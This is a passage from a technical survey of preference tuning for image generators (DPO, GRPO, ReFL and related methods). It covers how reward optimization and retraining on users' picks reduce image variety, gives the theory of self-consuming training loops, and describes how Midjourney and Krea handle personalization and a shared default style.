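| Same, with the penalty | PickScore | DreamSim | 0.647 | 0.401 |
| Flux, Flow-GRPO | HPSv2.1 | Range of art styles | 0.179 | 0.044 |
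| Flux, DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1 | Range of art styles | 0.179 | 0.130 |
| Flux, SRPO | HPSv2.1 | Range of art styles | 0.179 | 0.234 |

These losses are large. Liu and colleagues also report that the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains, fell from 79 to 37 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 73 to 36 for the newer model. Some of the lost variety may not matter much, however, because these measures also count variety that comes from failures, such as people drawn with three arms.

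SRPO, another tuning method, is the main exception. After SRPO tuning, Flux produced more varied faces, styles and layouts than before, and only the variety of lighting and tone fell, from 0.408 to 0.352. Flux's HPSv2.1 score also fell slightly, from 0.310 to 0.296, while the two GRPO methods raised it to about 0.36. SRPO may have preserved variety partly because it did not push the model as far toward that reward. But it raised a separate aesthetics score, so images can become better-looking without a general loss of variety.

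The evidence that Diffusion-DPO itself reduces variety is thinner. Wang and colleagues tracked two measures of variety while training on Pick-a-Pic and found that DPO's images were less varied than those of their own method, and that the gap widened during training. They show these results as curves and do not state how much variety was lost. They also found that DPO's images became less similar to a collection of real photographs during training, but that measure reflects both realism and variety. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the problem in a toy example with eight clusters of points, four of them labeled as preferred. After long enough DPO training, the model no longer covered the preferred clusters properly.

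DPO probably reduces variety less than training directly toward PickScore, because it changes the model less. Wang and colleagues found that DPO raised the average PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 21.04 to 21.55 on a standard set of test prompts. In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) used ReFL, which trains the generator directly with the reward model's gradient, and reached 23.55 on prompts from the same benchmark. The two groups used different settings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

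### When a higher score stops meaning a better image

*Over-optimization* means training a generator toward a reward model for so long that the scores keep rising after the images have stopped improving. For example, Sorokin and colleagues tuned SDXL toward PickScore with ordinary ReFL and with ImageReFL, their gentler version, and asked 20 people to compare the results. Ordinary ReFL had a slightly higher PickScore (24.71 against 24.60), but people found the ImageReFL pictures more attractive in 69% of comparisons, more faithful to the prompt in 61%, and more varied in 77%. In a related run with HPSv2.1 as the reward, the people in ordinary ReFL's images had increasingly similar faces, and the same spots of light appeared in the background.

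Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with Flux. The two GRPO methods raised HPSv2.1 scores, but the model's accuracy on a test of whether images contain the requested objects fell from 0.66 to 0.52. Adding CLIP to the reward, so that matching the prompt also counted, reduced the damage. With Flow-GRPO, the range of art styles was then 0.133 instead of 0.044, though still below the original 0.179. Much of this homogenization therefore came from the particular kinds of images that HPSv2.1 scores highly.

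Tuning an image generator toward whatever scores highest can reduce its variety even when the score doesn't reflect human taste. *Towards Better Alignment* (2025) reports on two methods for tuning models to make images match their prompts more closely. After 25,600 scored images, variety had fallen with both, although the newer method kept it almost unchanged for one type of prompt.

### Guidance and filtered data

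A strong guidance scale also makes images more alike, so a fair comparison has to keep it constant. Wang and colleagues used one fixed scale for each base model, so a higher scale at generation time should not explain DPO's lower variety. Sorokin and colleagues ran their tuned models without guidance because those models worked best that way, and ordinary ReFL still produced repetitive images.

Guidance could still affect the tuned model through the training data. Pick-a-Pic users usually preferred images made with strong guidance, so a model trained on their picks may learn to reproduce its effects. That would explain why some tuned models no longer need it. Researchers could test this by training only on pairs in which both images used the same guidance scale.

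Another possibility is that the model improves just from training on better pictures, and that the comparisons add little. The usual control is to train on the preferred images alone. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Wang and colleagues found that this raised PickScore to 21.74, higher than with DPO, and raised the aesthetics score from 5.25 to 5.80, compared with 5.42 for DPO. DPO scored much higher on CLIP's measure of prompt match, 35.4 compared with 33.6. So for this older model, much of the gain in looks could come from the preferred images alone, while learning from rejected images seems to help with following the prompt.

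The results for SDXL conflict. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) reports that training on preferred images alone made SDXL worse, which would make sense if many of those images were no better than SDXL's own. But Wang and colleagues' new method beat the original SDXL in 81% of automatic comparisons and the version trained on preferred images in only 58%, which suggests that training on those images had helped. The two groups may have trained SDXL differently.

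None of these controls isolates the effect of people's choices on variety. The most direct control would be to run DPO twice on the same pairs, once with the real labels and once with labels assigned at random. If variety fell equally in both runs, the cause would be the fine-tuning procedure or the images in the dataset, not what people chose.

### Methods for noisy feedback

DPO needs pairs of images, but many products record only a like or an upscale on a single image. A variant called Diffusion-KTO can learn from these separate labels, using a set of good images and a set of bad ones. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* points out that the two sets may differ in subject. If the bad set contains more cats, for example, the model may learn to avoid cats.

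That paper proposes a method called Diffusion-DRO, which does without rejected images altogether. It uses a small set of good examples and compares each one with an image the model has just made itself. Its loss for each comparison is

$$L = \max\left(m,\; (e_{\text{good}} - e_{\text{good}}^{\text{ref}}) - (e_{\text{own}} - e_{\text{own}}^{\text{ref}})\right)$$

This resembles the bracketed term in the Diffusion-DPO loss, with the model's own image in place of the rejected one. For that image, the error is the distance between the model's noise prediction and that of the recent copy that generated the image. Training therefore moves the model toward the good examples and away from its own recent predictions. Once the difference drops below the threshold $m$, the example has no further effect, which limits overfitting.

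This design makes sense for noisy picks, since a rejected image is often nearly as good as the chosen one. But in the experiments, the researchers used as good examples the 500 Pick-a-Pic images that scored highest on HPSv2, a reward model trained on annotators' votes, so they did not test the design on users' own picks. Unlike DPO, the method also has to generate new images throughout training.

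In a user study, people preferred Diffusion-DRO 75% of the time over the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 56.7% of the time over a DPO model that had first trained on the same 500 examples. The gain seems to be mostly in looks. On Pick-a-Pic test prompts, Diffusion-DRO beat the original 85% of the time on the aesthetics predictor's scores, but only 48% of the time on CLIP's. The main experiments do not measure variety, which matters for a method that learns from so few images.

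Karthik and colleagues replace people's choices with automatic rankings. They generated new images for Pick-a-Pic's prompts with several newer models and ranked them using five reward models, including PickScore. Their training rule gives more weight to mistakes near the top of a ranking, so confusing the best image with the worst is penalized more than confusing the middle two. They estimate that a dataset like this costs about $200, compared with nearly $50,000 for the second version of Pick-a-Pic. Averaging over five reward models should make it harder to exploit the quirks of any one of them, but the rankings will still reflect any tendency all five share, such as scoring glossy images higher.

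### Keeping variety, and what it costs

In the PickScore experiments, a stronger penalty for departing from the original model recovered little variety. Liu and colleagues explain that training applies the penalty only to images the generator currently makes. Once the generator has almost stopped making animals for "jaguar", it produces too few animal pictures for the penalty to bring them back.

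Their own method, DRIFT, rewards images for differing from others in the same group, adds noise to the prompts during training, and leaves out images with unusual scores. With PickScore as the reward, DRIFT raised the DreamSim measure of diversity for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.570, from 0.380 with GRPO, and achieved a higher PickScore reward too. The DreamSim gain overstates how much diversity DRIFT recovered, because DreamSim was part of the training reward. On the Vendi score, which was not part of the reward, DRIFT reached 45, compared with 37 for GRPO and 79 for the original model. DRIFT also has to generate twice as many candidate images as it trains on.

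Chen and colleagues try to correct the reward model instead. They noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy image, so they trained a general version of this correction before tuning the generator. The tuned Flux model produced more varied images than the original on all four of their measures. The method adds a training stage of about 2,000 steps, and the correction is specific to the reward model's bias.

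Wang and colleagues change DPO's measure of error. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and their method penalizes changes that would take the model's output outside that part more heavily than changes within it. It kept more variety than DPO and converged in fewer steps, so training took about half as long, though it used around 5% more memory. Because the method uses the original model to estimate which changes keep images realistic, it may work less well when that model is poor.

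Two other methods keep the original generator in use after tuning. Sorokin and colleagues use it for the early denoising steps, which settle the composition and poses, then switch to the tuned model for the details. With SDXL and PickScore, ImageReFL used the original for 35 of 40 steps, and its images for the same prompt differed from one another much more than ordinary ReFL's did (0.209 against 0.122 on a measure of visual distance). This approach requires keeping two full sets of model weights available.

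Jiang and colleagues run both models at every step and combine their noise estimates in the same way as ordinary guidance:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,\left(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

At $w = 0$ this is the original model, at $w = 1$ it is the DPO model, and values above 1 exaggerate what DPO learned. Scores improved up to a weight of about 6 and then declined. The researchers report that the method can achieve higher rewards and more variety than DPO alone. It doubles image generation time, although they also trained a single model to imitate the combination. With the two-model version, a product could let users set $w$, so someone who wants a picture of a blurry, badly lit pizza could set it to 0 to remove the effect of other people's preferences.

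## Retraining on the images users selected

Tuning on Pick-a-Pic changes a generator once. If people then pick among the tuned generator's images and a company trains the next version on those picks, the effects can build up. This can happen even when nobody is trying to learn preferences, because some training datasets consist of images that users selected.

A well-known example is *JourneyDB*, which Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) built by downloading 4,692,751 images and their prompts from Midjourney's public Discord channel. They wanted to test how well AI models understand generated images, such as by asking a model to guess an image's prompt. Other researchers have since used the images to train generators.

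JourneyDB contains only images that users upscaled, according to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024). The dataset omits the rejected images from each grid, as well as grids from which nobody upscaled anything.

JourneyDB doesn't include rejected images, so it can't be used for Diffusion-DPO. A generator can still learn from it through ordinary training, which treats every image as an example to imitate. Users' preferences then affect the result by determining which images are in the dataset.

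### Draw, pick, retrain

Ferbach and colleagues worked out what happens when this selection repeats. In each round, the generator draws $K$ images independently, and a user picks one according to the Luce choice rule. The next generator learns to produce images with the same frequencies as the picked ones. If $p_t(x)$ is the probability that the generator makes image $x$ in round $t$, then

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H_t(x), \qquad H_t(x) = K\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x) + w(x_1) + \dots + w(x_{K-1})}\right]$$

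where $w(x) = e^{r(x)}$ is the choice weight of an image with value $r(x)$, and $x_1, \dots, x_{K-1}$ are the other images in the set. $H_t(x)$ is $K$ times the image's average chance of being picked. An image that people pick as often as luck would predict has $H_t(x) = 1$ and keeps its share. Since $H_t(x)$ is always below $K$, no image can become more than four times as common in one round when users choose from four.

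Suppose a generator makes pictures in two styles, half of them in each, and the favored style has twice the choice weight $e^r$ of the other. Users who see one picture in each style therefore pick the favored one two times in three. With grids of four, the first round looks like this:

| Favored pictures in the grid | How often this happens | Chance that the user picks a favored one |
|---|---|---|
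| 0 | 6.25% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 40% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 86% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 100% |

Averaged over all grids, 63% of the picks are in the favored style, so the next generator makes it 63% of the time. Its users see grids that already lean toward that style, and they apply the same preference again. Larger candidate sets speed up the process:

| Images per set | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
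|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 58% | 66% | 74% |
| 4 | 50% | 63% | 74% | 83% |
| Very many | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |

With grids of four, the favored style's share passes 99% in the ninth round, although users prefer it two to one throughout.

### Where the loop ends

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average choice weight never falls, and that it rises faster when images differ more in value:

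$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}\left[e^{r}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\text{Var}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest value among the images the original generator can make. In the two-style example, the weights are 2 and 1, so the average starts at 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. The formula guarantees an average of at least 1.59 after one round, and the actual average is 1.63. Retraining removes the variation in value that drives the improvement, and the improvement stops only when every image has the same value.

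The loop ends at the original generator restricted to its highest-valued images:

$$p_*(x) = \begin{cases} p_0(x)\,/\,P_0(r = r_*) & \text{if } r(x) = r_* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $P_0(r = r_*)$ is the share of such images at the start, which has to be above zero for this result. Variety among equally valued images survives in its original proportions. If the favored style shows cats and dogs equally often and users value them equally, both will remain at half.

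Real images are rarely exactly equal in value, and in theory any difference eventually decides the outcome, but small differences take a very long time to do so. If one style had only 1% more choice weight, retraining on choices from grids of four would take nearly 300 rounds to raise its share from 50% to 90%. For a company that releases a few versions a year, only large differences matter, such as an obvious preference for gloss.

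The result is closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model approach that DPO simplifies. For very large candidate sets, $t$ rounds of retraining give

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

which is the solution of the tuning problem in the previous section with a penalty strength of $\lambda = 1/t$. Ten rounds therefore match one round of tuning at $\lambda = 0.1$, the setting at which the generator made cars for 89% of "jaguar" prompts. The retraining loop needs neither a reward model nor rejected images. A team that simply collects popular pictures as training data is optimizing for preferences, whether or not it means to.

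### Adding real images

The drift is limited if each round also includes images from a fixed source, such as real photographs. With a share $\alpha$ of this reference data, the update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average choice weight then stays above its level in the reference data, so the picks still have an effect. They also bounded how far the generator can drift, provided that $\alpha$ is greater than $1 - 1/K$. With grids of four, that means more than 75% reference data. At 80%, no image can become more than four times as common as in the reference data. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that above the same threshold the loop settles on the same distribution wherever it starts.

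Smaller amounts of reference data also help, though these guarantees don't cover them. In the two-style example, the favored style would reach 100% without any reference data. If the reference data contains both styles equally, the favored style settles at 89% with 10% reference data, 62% with half, and 54% with three-quarters.

This protection depends on the reference data staying the same. A company that collects new images from the web each year will also collect generated images that people liked enough to post. Ferbach and colleagues point out that LAION-5B, a large web dataset used to train image generators, already contains some generated images.

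### Airplanes and confident classifiers

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. They started with a generator trained on 50,000 of these pictures. In each round, the generator made 50,000 new ones, and simulated users following the Luce rule selected 2,500 for retraining. The values for that rule came from an image classifier that was 92.39% accurate on real pictures.

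In the first experiment, an image's value rose with the probability the classifier assigned to it showing an airplane. Over ten rounds of retraining, airplanes came to dominate the generated images, as the theory predicts.

The second experiment is more relevant to aesthetic appeal. An image's value increased with the classifier's confidence in the class it assigned, whichever class that was. This rule didn't explicitly favor any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. The class proportions became more and more unequal as retraining continued. When two-thirds of the training data was real, the proportions stayed roughly equal, and the average value still rose before leveling off.

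Gloss could work in the same way. Users may have no preference between cars and animals, but if the generator is better at making glossy cars than glossy animals, users who choose glossy images will choose cars more often. The simulation shows that this kind of bias can grow without anyone wanting it. It can't show how fast the bias would grow with human users, whose preferences may be weaker or less consistent than the classifier's scores.

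### Prompts, imperfect learning and skipped grids

The theory does not include prompts. It can still describe the images generated for a single prompt if retraining on the images users selected for that prompt doesn't affect other prompts. But real generators use the same network for every prompt, so retraining on the images selected for one prompt can change the images generated for others. The theory leaves out this effect, which is the main way that users' selections could make images more alike across prompts.

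It also assumes that each new generator exactly reproduces the frequencies of the images users picked. Under this assumption, a retrained generator can never produce a kind of image that the original could not. Real generators learn from limited samples and make mistakes, which can add new kinds of images but also lower quality from round to round.

Real users also don't pick exactly one image from every set. In the 2023 Midjourney logs, only a quarter of prompts led to an upscale. JourneyDB averages 2.7 images per distinct prompt, so some users must have upscaled several images from one grid or run the same prompt again. Upscaling two images from a grid weakens the selection and skipping a disappointing grid strengthens it, so the net effect could go either way.

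Another assumption is that people's values stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' tastes shift toward what the generator shows them. When all the training data comes from users' picks, their model can reach several different outcomes, and the image with an early advantage eventually takes over. With enough reference data, the outcome is the same whatever the starting point. Guo and colleagues warn of such a shift in taste when they say people will learn to prefer gloss. But the model assumes that tastes shift, so its results are not evidence that they do.

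### When users want different things

The result depends most on the assumption that everyone shares the same values. Zhao and colleagues relaxed it by adding random variation to each image's value, to represent both differences in taste and inconsistency. Without reference data, their loop still concentrates on the images with the highest average choice weight. It is also unstable, because a tiny change in values can change which of two nearly tied images eventually wins.

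Their model doesn't capture differences in intent very well, because it draws the variation separately for each image in a set. A user who wants the animal values every animal picture in the grid more highly, and independent variation can't represent that.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, allow for distinct tastes. In their model, which they call pluralistic curation, each pick follows one set of values with probability $q$ and a competing set with probability $1-q$. They proved that, under certain conditions, the loop keeps both groups' favorite images. The final share $a$ of the first group's favorites satisfies

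$$\frac{q - \kappa_1}{1 - \kappa_1} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{q}{1 - \kappa_2}$$

where the *leakage* $\kappa_1$ measures how much choice weight the first group gives to the second group's favorites, relative to its own, and $\kappa_2$ is the reverse. The lower bound can't go below 0 or the upper bound above 1. If each group cares only about its own favorites, both leakages are zero and $a$ equals $q$.

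The earlier "jaguar" example fits this model. Half the users want the car, so $q = 0.5$. The car seekers' values differ by 2.5 and the animal seekers' by 1.5, which gives leakages of $e^{-2.5} = 0.08$ and $e^{-1.5} = 0.22$. The formula puts the final share of cars between 46% and 64%, and solving for it directly gives 60%. A single pooled score would have produced 100% cars. Training on each user's own pick therefore preserves a variety of meanings that a shared reward model would eliminate.

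However, Falahati and colleagues derived their bounds for very large candidate sets, and real sets are small. In the same example with grids of four, the share of cars rises from 50% to 55% in the first round and eventually settles at about 71%. With pairs, it eventually reaches 100%.

The reason is easiest to see when animals are so rare that a set contains at most one. In a grid of four, about 31% of users pick the animal, which is more than the 25% expected by chance, so animals become more common again. In a pair, only 45% pick it, which is less than the 50% expected by chance, so animals keep declining. By the same arithmetic, if everyone has to pick from a grid of four, a kind of image that only 20% of users ever want will disappear, even if those users choose it every time they see it.

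Falahati and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee needs a further condition when sets are small. They tested how set size affects the loop in a toy simulation, but the smallest set had 16 images.

They also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment for 25 rounds with several competing tastes, each for a different class. The table converts entropy, their measure of class variety, into the number of equally common classes that would give the same entropy. FID measures how far the generated images are from the real collection, so lower is better.

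| Tastes guiding the picks | Equivalent number of classes | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Two, split 10 to 90 | 1.0 | 90.1 |
| Two, split 20 to 80 | 1.1 | 85.3 |
| Two, split 30 to 70 | 1.0 | 83.2 |
| Two, split 40 to 60 | 2.2 | 80.2 |
| Two, split evenly | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| Three, split evenly | 3.9 | 64.2 |
| Four, split evenly | 5.3 | 44.5 |
| Five, split evenly | 5.4 | 35.9 |

More tastes preserved more classes, as predicted. This partly explains the improvement in FID, since the real collection contains all ten classes. But a taste that guided 30% of the picks left almost no trace. A share that large should survive if leakage is low and the sets are large, so either high leakage or small sets could explain the failure. "Doesn't have to collapse" is a fair title, but an ordinary minority may not get the protection it suggests.

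Even when the model's conditions hold, the loop narrows the range of images within each group, because disagreement preserves variety only in the qualities people disagree about. Suppose some users who ask for a "jaguar" want the car and others want the animal, but both groups prefer glossy pictures. The generator will keep making both cars and animals, but glossy pictures will replace the plain ones of each.

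Competing tastes can also lead to a compromise. In a simulation with points on a plane, Falahati and colleagues moved two groups' favorite points closer together. When these were less than about 2 units apart, the generator produced a single cluster between them instead of two separate ones.

They describe the ideal outcome, with no leakage, as a fair bargain between the groups. A share of $a = q$ maximizes $g_1^{\,q}\, g_2^{\,1-q}$, a standard formula in bargaining theory, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are how much each group gains compared with getting only the other group's favorites. Each group's influence is then proportional to its picks and, as with the voting rule discussed earlier, does not depend on how much the group cares.

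In another test, they replaced the classifier's values with scores from PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetics predictor. Retraining on a single score gave an FID of roughly 60 to 72, while alternating among all three gave about 44 (lower is better). The improvement is encouraging because all three scores reward attractive pictures to some extent and could have pushed the generator in the same direction. But CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, far smaller than the images these scoring models were built to judge.

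### Generators that learn from one another

Midjourney users' picks in JourneyDB are usually used to train other generators, not Midjourney itself. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, studied networks of this kind, in which each generator trains on its own real data and on images generated by itself and others. Nobody selects images in their model. They define diversity as how much the generators' average outputs differ from one another, which corresponds to variety across users if people use different products.

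Take two generators that start with different real data and get half of their training images from each other. If each one learns its training mix exactly, the difference between their average outputs shrinks to a third of the difference between their real datasets. If half of each one's generated images are its own, it shrinks to a half. These figures follow from the researchers' formula for networks in which influence is mutual:

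$$D_{\text{out}} \le \frac{D_{\text{data}}}{(1 + \lambda\mu_2)^2}$$

where $D_{\text{data}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ are the squared differences among the real datasets and among the generators' outputs, $\lambda$ is the amount of generated data per unit of real data, and $\mu_2$ measures how well connected the network is. For networks with one-way influence, their upper bound is never less than twice $D_{\text{data}}$, so it doesn't prove that diversity falls.

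In one set of experiments, four generators trained on different parts of CIFAR-10, so that one had all ten classes while another had only cats and deer. The generators tended to become more alike when they used more of one another's images, and denser connections between them usually sped this up. Generators that trained only on their own output moved apart as their quality declined, so a high diversity score can reflect accumulating errors.

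In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) added both user picks and prompts to a system of two models, such as an image generator and a captioning model, that each train partly on the other's output. With enough real data, the pair settles into a stable state. Zhang and colleagues proved that more picks can make the final result worse in this system, whereas more picks bring a single model trained on its own output closer to users' preferences.

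This can happen because picks for one model also change the other. For example, if users pick dramatic pictures, the captioning model may learn to describe ordinary scenes in dramatic terms, and the image generator then learns from those captions. The proof covers small changes near the stable state and assumes a simpler training problem than that of neural networks. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with real models, more picks also did not always help.

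### Selected images in actual training data

None of these studies followed a commercial generator through several rounds of retraining on its own users' picks. The evidence from real systems covers only single steps of this loop.

Researchers train models on Midjourney images. *Diffusion-Sharpening* (2025) lists JourneyDB, a dataset of these images, among its training and evaluation datasets, and *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025), a survey, recommends it for teaching models detailed and artistic styles. But Midjourney images can be a tiny share of the training data. *Ming-Lite-Uni* (2025) reports 5.4 million among about 2.25 billion image-caption pairs, or 0.24%. In the two-style example, so little selected data would have almost no effect.

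Developers usually finish training on much smaller datasets, where selected material can make up a larger share. In the last training stage of *Growing Visual Generative Capacity for Pre-Trained MLLMs* (2025), about 1.4 million of the 7.8 million images were newly generated from JourneyDB prompts, replacing the pictures that Midjourney users chose. Selected images also become less useful as models improve. *Fine-T2I* (2026) names JourneyDB and Pick-a-Pic among the popular fine-tuning datasets but says that many images in such collections fall short of current models' resolution.

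Developers can narrow a generator's output without using picks. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a training stage as a way to move the model toward a more attractive and realistic subset of what it could make. The stage used millions of images selected by aesthetic scoring models and other filters, followed by human checks. Scoring models like these can pass on the taste of a small group. Ferbach and colleagues note that one public set of aesthetic ratings, which helped to filter part of LAION, came mostly from people in rich Western countries. They suspect a similar bias in JourneyDB.

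At least one commercial developer instead uses generated images as examples to avoid. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) reports that its developers labeled some generated images as "negative samples" during fine-tuning so that the model would make more natural pictures. They also found that fine-tuning on highly artistic images made the results more beautiful but less faithful to the prompt, so they changed how often the model saw each kind of image.

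## Midjourney and Krea: two commercial responses to a shared default style

When a prompt doesn't specify a style, the image generator has to supply one. By 2025, users were complaining that different companies' products kept supplying the same style, with bright colors, waxy skin and blurred backgrounds. Midjourney and Krea, which builds AI tools for creative work, have both tried to help users avoid it. Midjourney lets users build personalization profiles from their own ratings. Krea first trained a model on a deliberately narrow taste, then built one that covers many styles and added controls for moving between them.

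### Where Midjourney's default comes from

In *Personalization (--p)*, its 2024 announcement of profiles, Midjourney told users that every prompt leaves a lot "unspoken". It said its algorithms usually fill the gaps with their own preferences, which are really "the combined biases and preferences of our ...". Midjourney thus attributes its default style to pooled preferences, but it did not say which choices it pools or how it trains on them.

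Explicit ratings from users help shape the Midjourney model that everyone shares. In 2026, the company asked users in *High-res rating* to compare images at 2K resolution and say which was more "beautiful", so that it could tune versions 8.1 and 8.2. It had held such "ranking parties" before, but never at that resolution. In *Version 8.2*, it thanked users for the ratings that had made the release possible.

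| Signal | Midjourney's stated use | Whose images |
|---|---|---|
| Pair rankings on the website | Building the rater's profile | Mostly other people's |
| Likes on the Explore page | Building the user's profile | Mostly other people's |
| Ratings of a user's own version 8 images | Improving version 8 | The user's own |
| The 2026 "beautiful" rankings | Tuning versions 8.1 and 8.2 | Supplied by Midjourney |
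| Upscales, variations, downloads | None given in these announcements | The user's own |

Fan's 2023 guess that Midjourney trains on upscales therefore remains unconfirmed. The rating rounds suggest that upscales alone don't give the company everything it needs, but it could easily use both upscales and ratings.

The 2026 question covers only aesthetic appeal. The raters had not requested the images, so they couldn't have judged whether a picture was what the requester wanted. They could skip a pair, but a skip is as ambiguous as a tie in Pick-a-Pic. Training on the answers should make the default style more attractive to the raters. It doesn't directly help the model produce what a user intended, so Midjourney would have to improve that in other ways.

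It is also unclear how much of the "community" takes part. One heavy rater, whose test appears below, easily reached the daily list of top raters and concluded that too few people were rating images. If so, the default may reflect the taste of a small group of enthusiasts more than the typical subscriber's.

### Making and using a profile

At launch, users needed to rank roughly 200 pairs of images, or like that many images, to get a profile. They then added "--p" to a prompt or switched personalization on for all prompts. According to Midjourney's *Personalization*, the documentation for version 6, the "stylize" setting, which runs from 0 to 1000 and defaults to 100, controls how strongly the profile affects the image. Each profile has a short code, and anyone who copies the code into a prompt gets images in the profile owner's style.

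The company later made profiles quicker to build. Midjourney said in *Profiles and Moodboards* that a profile could start working after 40 ratings, would be fairly stable by 200, and would still improve noticeably by 2,000. Such diminishing returns are statistically expected. If every rating were equally informative and independent, a profile's error would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings. Going from 40 ratings to 200 would remove 55% of the error present at 40, and the next 1,800 ratings would remove only another 31%.

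Users could now also keep several profiles, or steer the style without rating anything by uploading a collection of pictures, called a moodboard. *Introducing personalization on mobile*, from niji・journey, a related service for anime-style images, says that users can blend profiles made for the same model. It also says that a profile needs some ratings before it becomes unique to the user, so a new one presumably starts close to a shared default.

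A profile built this way mainly records taste. Pair rankings might show that someone likes muted colors, but not whether they mean the animal or the car when they type "jaguar". Someone who wants photorealistic owls for a presentation and cartoon owls for a T-shirt could make a profile for each purpose, but would have to remember to switch between them.

### Versions 7 and 8

Profiles made for version 7 carried over to version 8, whose first test release came out on March 17, 2026. Midjourney urged testers to use their profiles, even at the maximum stylize setting of 1000. It also advised them to write longer and more specific prompts, so *Midjourney V8 Prompting* (2026), a guide on a personal blog, goes too far in arguing that version 8 shifts creative control from the prompt to the profile.

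When version 8.1 replaced version 7 as the default model, Midjourney said that personalization and aesthetics would stay consistent between the two. It then deliberately changed the default in version 8.2, promising bolder and edgier images, as well as profiles that reflect a user's taste much better, especially for people with many ratings. It also enlarged and improved the pool of images from which people build a profile. How users rate images seems to have changed too, since Geeky Gadgets describes version 8 users selecting and deselecting images in a grid. Such a grid could let a person accept several images or none, unlike a forced choice between two.

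Midjourney's *Using the Website* says that a user's main version 7 profile also works with version 8.2. This saves users from starting again, but their old ratings can't include reactions to anything new in version 8.2's style.

A profile also can't make up for a generator that misunderstands the prompt. The Decoder's *Midjourney V8 rolls out with 5x faster generation but charges 4x more* describes an informal test with a prompt for a horse riding an astronaut. The early version 8 did much worse than Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. This was only one prompt, but ranking pictures by taste is unlikely to help a model get the positions of the horse and astronaut right.

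### Gwern's 5,445 rankings

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern tested the ranking page by making 5,445 comparisons in about a week, before version 7 came out. He could see the profile working, and it helped him get away from the "Midjourney look", which he describes as too colorful, with too many single centered figures, especially sexualized women. But he felt he gained very little after about the first 400 rankings.

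Under the same square-root rule, going from 400 rankings to 5,445 should have cut the remaining error by nearly three-quarters. Either that error was already too small for him to notice or most of the later pairs taught the system little. Gwern blames the pairs. Many images were malformed or showed the same few subjects, some came up repeatedly, and a good model could have predicted most of his choices by then. A choice that a model predicts with probability $p$ carries, on average,

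$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. An even choice carries 1 bit and a choice that is 95% predictable carries 0.29, so Gwern reckons that one uncertain pair is worth more than three predictable ones. These figures are upper limits on what the system can learn about the user. If Gwern likes two images equally, his choice between them is a coin flip and reveals nothing about his taste, however uncertain the model was.

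He also objects to pairs that differ in every respect, such as a photograph of a swimsuit model and an abstract painting. If he prefers the painting, the reason could be the medium, the subject or the color. He would rather compare images that differ only in style, which would make each choice easier to interpret. Mismatched pairs are a less serious problem than the repetition.

Over hundreds of pairs, photographs, swimsuits and bright colors appear in different combinations, so a model can gradually separate their effects, as Bai and colleagues did for Pick-a-Pic users.

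Gwern ignored the prompts while rating because so many attractive images failed to follow them, so his rankings are evidence only of how appealing he found the images. He also had to force himself not to choose glossy, well-made but unoriginal images, particularly after many ratings. If other people tire in the same way, asking them for thousands of ratings could push both their profiles and the shared default toward that glossy style.

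As a remedy, Gwern proposes training a generator so that the best of its 100 images beats everyone else's best, rather than so that it wins most random comparisons. The two goals can favor different generators. Suppose one generator's images average 6 in quality with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. If quality follows a bell curve and people always choose the better image, the first generator wins 69% of single comparisons. But the best of 100 images averages 7.3 from the first and 10.0 from the second. Even in an ordinary grid of four, the second generator's best image is better on average, at 7.1 compared with 6.5. A company that tunes on pairs may therefore give up variety that would have helped users who pick from a grid. Gwern acknowledges that his goal is much harder to train for.

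A user who had ranked about 2,000 images replied to Gwern, agreeing that most of them were poor, but the user's profile had somehow captured a liking for narrative detail. Neither Gwern nor this user compared images blind. Gwern could have done so by saving his profile at 400 rankings and again at 5,445, then choosing between images made with each version without knowing which was which.

### Krea's objection to pooled taste

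Krea's first answer was to choose a style deliberately. In 2025, it released FLUX.1 Krea with Black Forest Labs, the developer of the Flux generators. Black Forest Labs called the model "opinionated" in *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*. Guo, Qian and colleagues found that it followed requests for unattractive pictures better than the other Flux models they tested.

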